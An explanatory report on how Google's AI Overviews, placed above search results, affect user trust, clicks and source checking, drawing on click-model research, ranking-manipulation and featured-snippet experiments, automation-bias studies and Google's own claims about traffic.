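# How placing AI answers above search results affects trust and source checking

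## AI answers on the results page and how checking is measured

An AI Overview is a short answer that Google's language models write in response to a search. Google shows it "at or near the top" of the results page (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining AI Overviews*), above the organic results, which are unpaid links ranked by Google's estimate of their relevance. For most of the history of web search, people with a question read down those links, picked a page and judged it. Now they often see a finished answer before they reach the links. This has raised worries that people believe whatever is at the top and stop opening the pages that would let them check it.

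In June 2026, Google put the monthly audience for AI Overviews at over 2.5 billion people, according to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*. Few of them went looking for an AI answer, since AI Overviews appear with ordinary searches and people don't have to choose to open them as they would a chatbot.

### The page from top to bottom

Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) mention the query "How do I clean a pizza stone?" in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*. A person who types it on a desktop computer typically sees the search box, a row of filters such as images and videos, the AI Overview, and then the organic results, each with a title and a short preview of text from the page. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recorded the searches of paid participants in the United States and counted seven to ten organic results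 on most pages. When an overview appeared, it was above all of the organic results more than 80% of the time.

Advertisements can sit above or below the overview. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending queries through Google and found an advertisement on 2.16% of the pages that had an overview, and above the overview on 0.51%. But two-thirds of their queries concerned sport or entertainment, and few were shopping searches. Moreno (2026), in *Google AI Overviews Shrink to 16% While Ads Jump to 40%*, used data from the marketing-software firm Semrush and reported advertisements with 40% of overviews, up from 3%. Shopping searches probably return pages with more advertisements than how-to searches do.

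The overview is a block of prose with links to web pages. Google shortens longer overviews and hides the rest behind a "Show more" button. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, a Pew Research Center study by Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), describes where the sources appeared in spring 2025. A desktop page showed up to three of them to the right of the text, with a "Show all" button for the others. A phone might show none until the user tapped "Show more". Xu and colleagues found a median of eight cited links per overview, so most sources were out of sight even on a desktop, and a phone user could read and follow the instructions without seeing where they came from. Google has since made sources easier to find. In October 2026 it announced clearer links and more context about sources in *More ways to connect with the web from Search* (Budaraju, 2026), and Gangwar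 (2026), in *Google is making it easier for you to find the websites*, reported that more links would appear within the text.

The sources cited in an overview overlap only partly with the organic results below it. Grossman and colleagues compared the two lists for each query and found that, on average, only 18% of the pages in either list appeared in both. Overlap is higher for whole websites than for single pages; Xu and colleagues found about 70% of the cited sites somewhere on the first page of results. A user who scrolls past the overview therefore sees a partly independent set of sources, which makes scrolling a more useful check than if both lists contained the same pages.

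Users cannot turn off Google's AI Overviews, which the help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* calls a core part of Search. They can select the "Web" filter to show only text links on a given results page, or add "-AI" to a query to remove the overview. The help page warns that overviews will contain mistakes and advises readers to "always check important info in more than one place."

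### From featured snippets to AI Mode

Google answered questions on its results page long before it used a language model to write the answers. Knowledge panels gave facts about people and places. Featured snippets, which the marketing site Shno dates to 2014, show an extract from a single web page in a box above the organic results. An AI Overview combines several pages into new text, so a reader who doubts a sentence must first work out which link supports it, whereas a reader who doubts a snippet knows which page to open.

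Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024. 9to5Google (2024) noted that Google presented them as another Search feature, alongside panels and snippets, and that they would push web links down the page, sometimes out of view. AI Overviews expanded from seven countries in 2024 to 229 countries and territories in 2025.

In 2025 Google added AI Mode, a conversational search page that replaces the ranked list with an AI answer. A box labelled "Ask anything" in an expanded AI Overview carries the user's next question into AI Mode. Goodwin (2026), in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*, cites data from the web-analytics firm Similarweb showing that AI Mode handled 6.8% of searches in October 2026, so the ordinary results page still handled the great majority.

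Google kept changing its search pages through the second half of 2026. *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode* (Kerns, 2026) reported that some desktop overviews opened at full length from August. In November, Google added to its desktop homepage a sidebar of the user's recent AI searches (Schwartz, *Google Officially Rolls Out Collapsible Sidebar On Search*, 2026) and a button that switches between Search and AI Mode (Schwartz, *Google Search AI Mode Toggle Seems Pivot Like*, 2026). The age of a study therefore matters more here than in most fields, because participants in early 2025 saw shorter overviews, with fewer links in the text, than people see now.

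### How often an AI Overview appears

The measured share of searches that show an AI answer ranges from about one in seven to nearly nine in ten. The highest figure comes from a vendor's blog post, Peec AI's *AI Overviews is the most undertracked AI search*. The most recent figures, from July 2026, appear in Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026), which relays them from Similarweb and Semrush.

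| Source | Date of the data | What the source counted | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | March 2025 | Google searches by a panel of 900 US adults | 18% |
| Moreno, from Semrush | November 2025 | 10 million keywords | under 16% |
| Grossman and colleagues | December 2025 | 5,000 queries from real users, run again by the researchers | 51.5% |
| Agarwal and Sen | January–February 2026 | 70,132 searches by 770 US desktop users | 42% |
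| Xu and colleagues | March–April 2026 | 55,393 trending queries | 13.7% |
| Peec AI | April 2026 | 500,000 prompts | 86.7% |
| Search Engine Roundtable | July 2026 | Queries tracked by Similarweb and by Semrush | about 43% and 48% |

Growth explains part of the spread in estimates. Similarweb's own series rose from about 15% to 43%. But Semrush's figure of under 16% and Grossman and colleagues' figure of 51.5% are only weeks apart, so most of that gap must come from the choice of queries.

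The rates differ partly because of how the queries were phrased. Google has written that overviews suit "more complex questions that might have previously taken multiple searches", and in both samples queries phrased as questions ("How do I clean a pizza stone?" rather than "pizza stone") produced overviews more often. Among the trending queries, 64.7% of questions produced an overview, compared with 9.5% of other queries. In the full set of 11,500 queries that Grossman and colleagues assembled, which includes the 5,000 in the table, the rates were 89.9% and 51.9%. Questions made up 36% of that full set but under 8% of the trending queries. If the trending sample had the same share of questions and kept its own rates, its total would rise from 13.7% to roughly 29%, still less than half of the 65.6% found across the full set.

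Subject matter probably explains much of the remaining difference. Google limits overviews on fast-moving topics, and many trending queries are about such topics. In March 2026, the tracking firm Newzdash found overviews on about 60% of health queries and about 5% of breaking-news queries (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google AI Overviews Show Less Often For Breaking News*, 2026).

The 42% from Agarwal and Sen is the most useful figure for ordinary searching because it comes from whatever their participants looked up, on the pages Google served them. It covers only desktop Chrome users whom the researchers recruited through a paid-survey site. The queries in the 51.5% sample also came from real users, but four-fifths of them were searches for information, the type most likely to bring up an overview. Everyday searching may include more queries meant to reach a known website.

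Pew's panel was more representative than either, but its 18% is old and may be slightly high for March 2025. The researchers did not save the pages that panelists saw that month. They ran the searches again on 10 and 11 April, when nearly every tracking firm was reporting an increase in AI Overviews, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search With More AI Overviews* (2025). The July 2026 figures are close to Agarwal and Sen's. A fair estimate for the second half of 2026 is that somewhat over four in ten searches show an AI answer, with a much higher share for searches that start with "how".

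### What counts as a check

Trusting an answer, relying on it and verifying it are different. *Stated trust* is how far people say in a survey that they believe a source. *Reliance* is acting on an answer or adopting it, regardless of stated trust. *Verification* is comparing an answer with a source or another account before accepting it.

Suppose an AI overview advises scraping a pizza stone and keeping soap off it. One cook says in a survey that AI answers are unreliable but relies on this one anyway, despite that low stated trust, because a ruined stone would be no great loss. Another cook thinks well of AI answers but still glances at two other pages first.

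Researchers approach all this through four measures: attention, clicks, stated trust and the correctness of the final answer. Each has its own blind spot.

Attention can be measured with eye-tracking equipment, which records fixations, the brief pauses of the eye on one spot. A cheaper method is to log which part of the page was on the screen and for how long. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) combines a log of that kind with a record of clicks and users' ratings of each overview on a five-point satisfaction scale. Attention data can capture users reading the preview text under the organic results, which click data miss. For example, a cook who reads three previews warning against soap has compared the overview with other accounts and may see no reason to open any of them. But a fixation on a preview doesn't show whether the user was comparing or just glancing past, and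 a screen log shows only what was there to read. Satisfaction ratings don't settle whether users checked the answer either, because people can be satisfied with a wrong one.

Much of the evidence from everyday searching consists of clicks, which are easy to record in bulk. Chapekis and colleagues looked at the next address each panelist visited after a results page. They counted a click on a source if the address matched one of the first three links in the overview, and a click on a result if it matched another link on the page. Another Google search counted as continuing to search, and any other address as leaving for a different site. Exiting the browser for five seconds or more ended the session. These rules can miss source checking. A cook who pressed "Show all" and opened the fifth source would not be counted as clicking on a source, and one who typed in the address of a trusted baking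 site to compare its advice would be counted as leaving for a different site.

It is also easy to mistake a click for source checking. People also click to buy a product, to look at photographs, or because they wanted that website from the start. *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) explains that since December 2026 Google has shown site owners how many clicks reach them from these two features. Site owners cannot tell from that number why anyone came.

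A *zero-click search* is one after which the user opens no outside website from the results page. Zero-click totals don't measure how often people fail to check an answer, and they vary widely depending on what is counted. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an analysis of Similarweb data by the research firm SparkToro, in which up to 68% of US Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a visit to an outside site. PPC Land reported figures from the analytics firm Datos for US desktop searches in March 2026, in which 22.4% ended without a click and 44.9% led to an organic click. In the remaining third or so, people presumably searched again, clicked an advertisement or moved to another Google page. Counting all of those as zero-click raises the Datos figure to 55%, much nearer to SparkToro's. Agarwal and Sen define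 a zero-click search as one with no click on an unpaid outside link, so they also count searches in which the user opens only an advertisement.

Researchers measure stated trust with surveys. Before their experiment began, Agarwal and Sen asked participants to rate their trust in AI-generated information from 1 to 5, and the average was a little under 3.4. This rating covers AI information in general, but people decide whether to check a particular answer. Someone who gives a 3 may treat an answer about a pizza stone very differently from one about a drug dose.

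Correctness, meaning whether users end up with the right answer, is the measure closest to what they care about. Researchers can score it only where they already know the right answer, which mostly confines it to set tasks. It also doesn't distinguish careful users from lucky ones. Xu and colleagues broke 7,491 overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with the pages the overview cited. The cited pages supported 89% of the claims and contradicted 2.7%. No cited page mentioned the rest. The unsupported share could be nearer 5% than 11%, because the researchers did not read the social-media and video pages that some overviews cite. A supported claim can still be false, but a user who accepted every claim without opening a source would agree with the sources about nine times in ten. Experimenters therefore have to show people answers that contain mistakes to find out whether they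 catch them.

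## The view that a top answer makes people stop checking

Some researchers expect people to accept the answer at the top of a results page without opening the sources below it. The psychologist Robert Epstein has made similar arguments since 2015, when he was studying ranked links. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (2022), Epstein, Lee and colleagues wrote that people worldwide were increasingly "simply accepting the answers they see in answer boxes" or hear from voice assistants. They called any device that gives a simple answer to a question an "answer bot", a definition that also covers Google's AI Overviews, which launched later. A 2025 paper from the same group, *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, notes that ChatGPT and similar systems have added to concern about online influence.

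Most of the evidence for this view predates AI answers. It comes from research on how search rank affects clicks and beliefs, and on how people use automated aids in settings such as cockpits.

### Why people click on what is at the top

The first organic result usually gets far more clicks than the second, partly because search engines try to put the best page first. The rest of the gap is *position bias*, the tendency to look at and click higher-placed items more than their quality explains. A search engine that learned from raw clicks would keep promoting whatever it had already put at the top, so engineers built models to remove this bias from click records. Those models also help explain why a top answer might discourage checking.

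The simplest is the examination model:

chance of a click at rank k = chance that the user sees rank k × chance that the item appeals once seen

If 40% of users see the second result and it appeals to 30% of those who see it, 12% of users click on it.

The cascade model, which Nick Craswell and colleagues tested in 2008, assumes that users read results from the top, click on the first one that appeals to them, and stop. The chance of a click at rank k is then the chance that the result appeals multiplied by the chance that nothing above it did. If every result appeals to 30% of users, the first gets clicks from 30% of users, the second from 21% (0.7 × 0.3) and the third from about 15%. If an AI Overview above these results satisfies 60% of users, who then stop, only 40% reach the first organic result. The share of users who click on it falls from 30% to 12%, although the page it links to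 is as good as before.

Both models assume that an item is equally appealing wherever it appears. But people may also take a high rank as a sign of quality, which is called *trust bias*. *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020) describes a model that allows for this by separating an item's real relevance from the relevance users perceive. Near the top of the list, users are more likely to perceive an item as relevant even when its title and preview text suggest otherwise. The formula becomes:

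chance of a click at rank k = α(k) × chance that the item is relevant + β(k)

Here β(k) is the chance that a user clicks on an irrelevant item at rank k, and α(k) is how much relevance adds to that chance. A large β at rank 1 means people click on poor results because they come first. *Practical and Robust Safety Guarantees for Advanced Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2024) points out that the formula reduces to the examination model if β is zero at every rank. Engineers still find it hard to separate the two biases. Gong, Ai and colleagues (2026) write in *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* that existing methods mainly correct for position bias and cannot handle several biases together.

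An example with invented numbers shows why it is hard. Of 1,000 people who search for how to clean a pizza stone, 300 click on the first result and 120 on the second. Everyone sees the first result. At least three explanations fit those counts:

| Explanation | Share who see the second result | Share of those who click on it | Clicks on it | Clicks on the same page if it moves to first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
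| Low visibility | 40% | 30% | 120 | 300 |
| Misplaced trust in rank | 100% | 12% | 120 | 300 |
| The first page really is better | 100% | 12% | 120 | 120 |

Researchers could test whether the first page is better by swapping the two results. If it is, clicks would follow the page to its new position. If clicks stay with the top position, the swap would not show whether people missed the lower result or trusted the top one too much. To find out, researchers also need to know where people looked. This matters for source checking because displaying the other sources more prominently might lead people to compare if they had missed those sources, but would do less if they had seen them and skipped them out of trust in the top item.

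### Experiments that changed Google's order

*Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007) combined eye-tracking with secret changes to the ranking of search results. Cornell undergraduates used Google to complete ten tasks, such as finding the homepage of Michael Jordan the statistician or the location of the tallest mountain in New York. In the first phase, which produced usable eye data from 29 students, everyone saw Google's own order. They looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked on the first much more.

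For the second phase, the researchers recruited 22 more students and intercepted their Google results pages. One group saw the results in normal order, another saw the top two swapped, and a third saw the whole page in reverse order. None of the students suspected the manipulation. Separate judges then compared the results by how promising their titles and preview text looked.

The clearest evidence comes from pages where a student clicked only one of the top two results. In the normal and swapped groups combined, when the judges preferred the first result, students chose it 34 times and the second twice. When the judges preferred the second, students still chose the first more often, 15 times to 9. When the judges rated the two equally, students chose the first 20 times and the second 4 times. These counts are small and come from a few students, but the effect of position was statistically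 significant in both groups.

Students did notice when the results were poor. On the reversed pages they looked further down, and the average rank of the results they clicked rose from 2.66 to 4.03. But they still ended up with slightly less relevant results than students who saw the normal order. Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, in *In Google we trust*, concluded that students had "substantial trust" in Google's ability to rank results. Their paper shares its conditions, number of tasks and most of its authors with the second phase of Joachims and colleagues' study, so the two papers probably report the same experiment and should not count as independent evidence.

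Neither paper establishes how much of the effect was trust. Joachims and colleagues inferred trust from the clicks and called the inference a conjecture. Low visibility may also have contributed, since their eye data show that in the first phase, students who clicked on the first result had looked at the second beforehand only 57% of the time. Many of them may have taken the first result that seemed good enough, an effort-saving habit that *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) discusses alongside trust in rank. An economics article by Glick and colleagues gives trust more weight. They found that rank affects clicks partly through attention, but mainly because users rely on the search engine's reputation in place of the individual website's.

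Trusting the order can also be sensible. In the group that saw Google's normal ranking, the judges preferred the first result on 36 pages and the second on 20, and rated them equal on 29. A student who always took the first result would have got the better one, or one just as good, about three times in four. In click modelling, "bias" means only that clicks are an inaccurate measure of relevance, not that users are being foolish. The experimenters made a normally useful ranking misleading and gave the students no reason to suspect it.

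A student who trusted Google's first link still opened a page and read a source, while someone who puts the same trust in an AI Overview may open nothing and so have fewer chances to notice a mistake. But an overview shows its full text, so a reader who knows something about the subject can judge what it says instead of relying on its position. Habits may also have changed, as the title of a later eye-tracking study suggests: *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*.

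### Biased rankings and undecided voters

Epstein and Robertson tested whether rank changes what people believe as well as what they click on. In 2015, they reported five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact*. They found that rankings favouring one candidate could shift voting preferences by 20% or more, and called this the search engine manipulation effect.

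In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2017), Epstein, Robertson and colleagues repeated the test with the 2015 British election. Participants read short, neutral biographies of David Cameron and Ed Miliband and said how they would vote. They then had up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine before saying again how they would vote. Everyone could open the same 30 web pages, 15 favouring each candidate. One group saw the most pro-Cameron pages first, another the most pro-Miliband pages, and a control group saw the two kinds alternate. Votes for the candidate the ranking favoured rose by 39.0%, close to the 37.1% in the earlier experiment.

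These percentages are easy to misread. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, give the counts behind one of them. Of the 246 people who saw biased results, 124 held the view that the ranking favoured before searching, and 155 did afterwards. The researchers report a shift of 25.0% because the increase of 31 is a quarter of 124, but the net change was only about 13% of the group. By the same arithmetic, a rise of 39% would take a candidate from half of the votes to about 70%, which is still a large change for one search session. Epstein has also said in interviews that as many as 80% of voters can shift, but that figure applies only to some demographic groups. Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, contrasts it with the 20% in the original abstract.

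The participants could have corrected for the ranking by opening pages further down, and they were apparently willing to do so when they had a reason. In the 2017 experiments, a banner warning that the ranking was biased led them to spend more time on lower results and click on them more, and the shift fell to 22.1%. Labels showing which candidate each result favoured reduced it to 13.8%.

The design probably exaggerates how much a ranking influences voters in ordinary life. The researchers look for people without firm views and often choose elections in which participants have no stake. For most participants, the mock search engine is almost the only source of information, and they vote again minutes later. The Indian experiment is a partial exception. According to Communications of the ACM, it involved 2,150 voters and concerned an election under way in their own country.

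Epstein and colleagues' 2022 experiments are closer to AI Overviews because they put an answer box above the links. American participants searched for information about the 2010 Australian election. Some saw a box reading "Julia Gillard is the better candidate", and others saw one favouring Tony Abbott. In one experiment the results below the box were balanced, and votes for the candidate in the box rose by 38.6% among the 119 people who saw a box. Their ratings of the candidates' likeability and trustworthiness did not change significantly in that candidate's favour. With nothing at stake, participants may have used the box to settle a choice they hardly cared about.

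The same experiments counted how many search results participants clicked on. When the answer box agreed with a biased ranking, the average fell from 4.25 to 3.35. When the results were balanced, it fell from 4.00 to 3.45, a difference small enough to be chance. People with an answer box may have checked a little less, but they still opened more than three pages on average, in a task that asked them to research the candidates.

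### Wrong and one-sided featured snippets

In *Featured Snippets and their Influence on Users' Credibility Judgements*, Bink, Zimmerman and Elsweiler (2022) asked 96 people in the United Kingdom whether four medical treatments work, such as melatonin for jet lag. They took the correct answers from Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of clinical studies. For each question, participants answered, rated the credibility of every item on a results page, and answered again. The page had either ten ordinary results or nine results below a featured snippet that was correct, incorrect or opposed to the participant's first answer.

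The number of participants with the right answer fell from 60 of the 96 to 31 after they saw the incorrect snippet. It rose from 58 to 72 with the correct snippet and went from 67 to 63 with no snippet. Participants also became more confident whatever they saw. Their average confidence on a seven-point scale rose from 3.4 to 4.9 after the incorrect snippet and from 3.5 to 4.9 after the correct one. The researchers' significance tests seem to count each participant ten times, once for every result on the page, which makes the results look more certain than they are. But the fall from 60 to 31 is far too large to be due to chance, even when each person is counted once.

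Participants had to rate all ten items, so they are unlikely to have followed the snippet because they overlooked the other results. But the page was evenly divided between correct and incorrect information, so the previews could not settle the question. On a real results page, most of the previews might contradict a wrong answer. Participants also couldn't open any of the pages. The experiment therefore shows how much people believed a prominent snippet when they had little else to go on, but not whether they would have checked it.

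People who were initially unsure were much easier to mislead. After seeing the incorrect snippet, 80% of participants with low initial confidence gave a wrong answer, compared with 44% of confident participants. Someone who searches because they don't know the answer is more like the low-confidence group.

In *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes*, Bink, Schwarz and colleagues (2023) let participants open pages. They recruited 182 people with mild or neutral views on school uniforms, intellectual property or whether obesity is a disease. Each person saw a snippet arguing for one side, above results that alternated between the two. On a seven-point scale, people who saw a snippet in favour moved 0.55 points towards that position on average, and people who saw one against moved 0.28 points the other way. This is a medium to large effect by the usual conventions.

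Only 17.6% of participants clicked on anything, and about half of all clicks went to the page the snippet came from. This fits the view that a top answer makes people stop checking, but every participant saw a snippet, so we cannot tell how many would have clicked without one. The low click rate may be due as much to participants being paid to do a task about an opinion they did not hold strongly.

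Many participants also thought about what they read. In their written explanations, some weighed arguments from several results, and one remarked that the snippet didn't seem to come from a reputable source. When the snippet opposed a participant's mild initial view, only 14% switched to its side. These topics have reasonable arguments on both sides, and moving towards a good argument is not a mistake. Bink and colleagues' earlier experiment used factual questions, so it is stronger evidence that a top snippet can mislead people.

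### Automation bias

Psychologists who study pilots and other operators have found a similar habit called *automation bias*, in which people accept an automated system's output instead of searching for or weighing evidence themselves. It leads to two types of error. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In a *commission error*, a person follows the system when it is wrong, either without checking other information or despite it. For example, if an AI Overview about pizza stones leaves out a warning to let the stone cool before washing it, a cook who relies on the overview and cracks a hot stone under the tap has made an omission error. If the overview recommends soap, a cook who uses it even though the previews below advise against it has made a commission error.

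*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target, watch four gauges and press a button whenever their aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told these students that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and map were always accurate. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six.

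Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

These students underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when it was right about 94% of the time. They relied on it anyway, so a low opinion of AI answers in a survey is weak evidence that someone checks them. Still, students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors of both types, while those who felt that it relieved them of responsibility made more.

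The students with the aid did better overall than those without it, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.7, although Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the research as a warning about cockpit design. They gained more on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly than they lost on the other 12. The same could be true of AI Overviews, which Xu and colleagues found to agree with their cited sources about nine times in ten. A person who accepts every overview could get more answers right than someone who searches without them and gives up early, and still miss most of the errors that a check would have caught.

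Skitka's second experiment tested ways to make people check, using 144 students who worked alone or in pairs. A second crew member made no difference to either type of error. Neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction from the aid, or telling students in training that they must verify. Google's advice to check important information in more than one place is a similar reminder, so these results give little reason to expect much from it. Explaining the two types of error in training reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 after normal training, but had no effect on omission errors.

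In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey were more pessimistic about training, concluding that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. Skitka's result is compatible with that conclusion, since students who had learned about commission errors still made more than two each.

Parasuraman and Manzey also traced overreliance to attention. People monitor an automated system less closely when other tasks distract them, as the moving target did in Skitka's simulator. Someone looking up how to clean a pizza stone usually has only one task and plenty of time, which should make checking easier. But a searcher has to open a page, find the relevant passage and decide whether to believe it, while Skitka's students could check an instruction by glancing at a gauge they knew to be accurate.

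## The view that a good answer makes the visit unnecessary

For some questions, opening a page gains the searcher nothing. Someone who asks when the next full moon is and reads the date at the top of the results page already has what they wanted. On this view, a searcher who doesn't click has been well served by the search engine, and a fall in visits to websites doesn't show that people have become gullible. Google is the view's most prominent advocate and has a commercial interest in it, since many publishers blame AI Overviews for lost traffic. The idea is older than AI Overviews, though, and people working for search companies did much of the early research on it.

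### Google's case

In August 2025, Liz Reid, Google's head of Search, set out the company's position in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (Reid, 2025). She wrote that total organic clicks from Google to websites had been "relatively stable" over the previous year, and that slightly more of them were "quality clicks", which she defined as clicks where the user doesn't quickly click back. She said people with a quick question might stop at the overview, but people who wanted to explore a subject or buy something still clicked. She also said that traffic was moving towards forums, videos and first-hand accounts, so some sites could lose visitors while the total held steady.

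In later interviews Reid called the lost visits "bounce clicks", arguing that a person who used to open a page, pick up one fact and return to Google now gets the fact from the overview. Search Engine Journal's *Google Pushes "Bounce Clicks" Explanation For AI Overview Traffic Loss* traces the argument through an October 2025 interview with the Wall Street Journal and an April 2026 podcast with Bloomberg. In November 2026, Reid gave the example of a web page that exists only to tell people the time zone in Japan. *Google Says Users Don't Just Want AI* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Reid contrasted this page with fashion blogs, whose regular readers still want to hear from other people.

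In a May 2025 post quoted by MediaPost, Google also said that people who use AI Overviews are happier with their results and search more often. It put the increase in searches at over 10% in its biggest markets, such as the United States and India, for the types of queries that show overviews.

Even if AI Overviews remove only bounce clicks, some of the lost visits could be ones in which people verified something. For example, a cook who reads that soap ruins a pizza stone might open a baking site, find the same warning and return to Google within seconds. The cook has successfully checked the claim, but by Reid's definition the visit is not a quality click. Quick returns also include visits to useless pages and to pages that answered the question at once.

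A rise in average click quality also doesn't necessarily mean that websites gained readers. If 40 of every 100 clicks are bounces and overviews eliminate 20 of them, the share of quality clicks rises from 60% to 75%, but their number stays at 60. Reid also claimed that the number of quality clicks rose slightly, which would be better evidence, but gave no figures.

### What Google has published

Reid's 2025 post contained no charts or percentages, and Search Engine Journal found no supporting data in the two later interviews. Google has not published the share of clicks that ended in a quick return before and after AI Overviews, or the satisfaction data behind its claim that people are happier. It could measure both by withholding overviews from a random group of users. Agarwal and Sen did this on a smaller scale and found no measurable difference in bounce rates, according to Search Engine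 Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality*.

Total clicks can stay fairly stable even if clicks fall sharply on searches that show an overview. In the same experiment, described in Agarwal and Sen's *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, overviews cut organic clicks by 39.8%. Suppose overviews appear on 18% of searches, as in Pew's March 2025 data, and that these searches used to produce as many clicks as any others. If the number of searches with overviews grows by 10% and each loses 39.8% of its clicks, Google's total falls by only about 6%, which someone might reasonably call "relatively stable". With overviews on 42% of searches, the share Agarwal and Sen recorded in early 2026, the total would fall by about 14%, so a claim of stability that was roughly true in August 2025 could be out of date.

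In July 2026 Nick Fox, a Google executive, said that AI features in Search send billions of clicks to websites every week. Southern (2026), in *Google Puts A Number On AI Search Clicks, Without The Data*, noted that outsiders cannot check the figure. It is also less impressive given the size of the audience. Three billion clicks a week, for example, would be little more than one click a week for each of the 2.5 billion people who see AI Overviews in a month.

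In June 2026, Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) announced that site owners could see how often links to their sites appeared in AI features. Google added click data in December. Schwartz (2026), in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*, quotes Google's claim that half of the sites that appear daily in its AI features get a higher click-through rate (clicks divided by the number of times a link appeared) there than in Search overall. The claim implies that the other half get the same rate or a lower one, and it counts all sites equally, whether they are hobby blogs or national newspapers.

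Early checks by outsiders were less favourable. Southern (2026), in *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR*, found that the combined click-through rate for ten sites was less than half as high in AI features as in web search. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, also found lower rates in AI features on most of the sites he examined, but warned that they were not a fair sample of the web. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad*, reported that the rates other site owners shared online were mixed.

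None of these figures show whether the overview replaced a visit. Suppose a page used to get 100 clicks and now gets 20 from the overview and 40 from the organic result below it. Its owner can see the 20 overview clicks in the new report, but not the 40 lost clicks. Wilson-Beales makes the same point about displaced traffic in general.

### Good abandonment

Search engineers used to treat a search without a click as a failure. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), all at Google, argued in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* that this was often a mistake. They defined *good abandonment* as a search in which the results page itself met the user's need, so the user had no reason to click or rephrase the query.

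To estimate how common it was, they sampled searches from Google's logs for a week in autumn 2008, in the United States, Japan and China. They counted a search as abandoned if the user neither clicked nor searched again within 24 hours. Then they read each query and judged whether an ideal results page could have met the need behind it. In the United States, they judged that it could or might have for 54.8% of abandoned searches on phones and 31.8% on computers. The Chinese and Japanese figures were lower, but the share was higher on phones than on computers in every country. Web pages loaded slowly on phones in 2008, and people often used phones for simple questions such as the address of a shop.

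These percentages are upper limits. The researchers also checked Google's results pages and judged that they clearly or possibly met the need in about 56% of the promising cases on computers and 70% on phones. But someone who asked for a taxi fare from LaGuardia airport, for example, wanted a short answer that Google didn't yet show. Li and colleagues couldn't ask users whether they were satisfied, and they acknowledged that their guesses could be wrong. One of them had searched for "iupui" during a basketball game just to learn the university's full name, and would have misclassified his own query.

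*Google the Gatekeeper* (Gleason, Hu and colleagues, 2023) summarises a 2012 study by Diriye and colleagues that did ask users and found a smaller role for good abandonment. Participants abandoned 22% of their queries and were satisfied with 38% of those abandonments, or about 8% of all queries.

AI Overviews have greatly widened the range of questions that a results page can answer. In 2009, Li and colleagues listed "how to ace an amazon phone interview" among the queries that no results page could satisfy, because a useful answer was too long for a preview. A question about cleaning a pizza stone would have been in the same group. An overview now gives several paragraphs on either. But a longer answer contains more claims that could be wrong, and the definition of good abandonment doesn't include accuracy. If a cook reads confidently worded advice to use soap and leaves satisfied, the search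 would count as a good abandonment, even if the stone later tastes of soap.

### Clicks under direct answers

In an early study of answers shown above search links, *Addressing People's Information Needs Directly in a Web Search Result Page*, Chilton and Teevan analysed over 200 million queries from Bing's logs for one week in August 2010. They compared 15 types of answer, including weather forecasts, dictionary definitions and currency conversions, and reported clicks relative to the average across all 15.

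After a dictionary answer, people clicked on the answer about 0.31 times as often as average and on the ordinary results alone about 0.30 times as often. Chilton and Teevan concluded that the definition was "cannibalizing" clicks because it had met the need. The time-zone answer fits this explanation less well. It gave the local time in full and contained no links, yet people clicked on the results below it 1.32 times as often as average. One query that led to such clicks was "what time is it in italy". Those people may have wanted a time converter or a map rather than a second opinion, but Reid's example of a needless web page was evidently useful to some people in 2010.

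Chilton and Teevan could not tell from clicks whether people valued an answer, so they looked at whether people returned for more answers. By their fitted curves, for every 100 people who saw a weather answer once in a fixed number of searches, about 23 saw one twice. For short factual answers, such as an actor's height, the figure was about 9. They took repeat use as a sign of satisfaction, much as Google does when it says that people with AI Overviews search more.

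But people can repeat a search for other reasons. They have more reason to look up the weather again than an actor's height, because the weather changes every day. Chilton and Teevan found that people who repeatedly saw Twitter answers often typed the same query again, apparently to reach a website such as YouTube, so the answer kept appearing whether or not they wanted it. More searching with AI Overviews could likewise mean that people are asking questions they would once have given up on, or that they are searching again because the first answer was incomplete.

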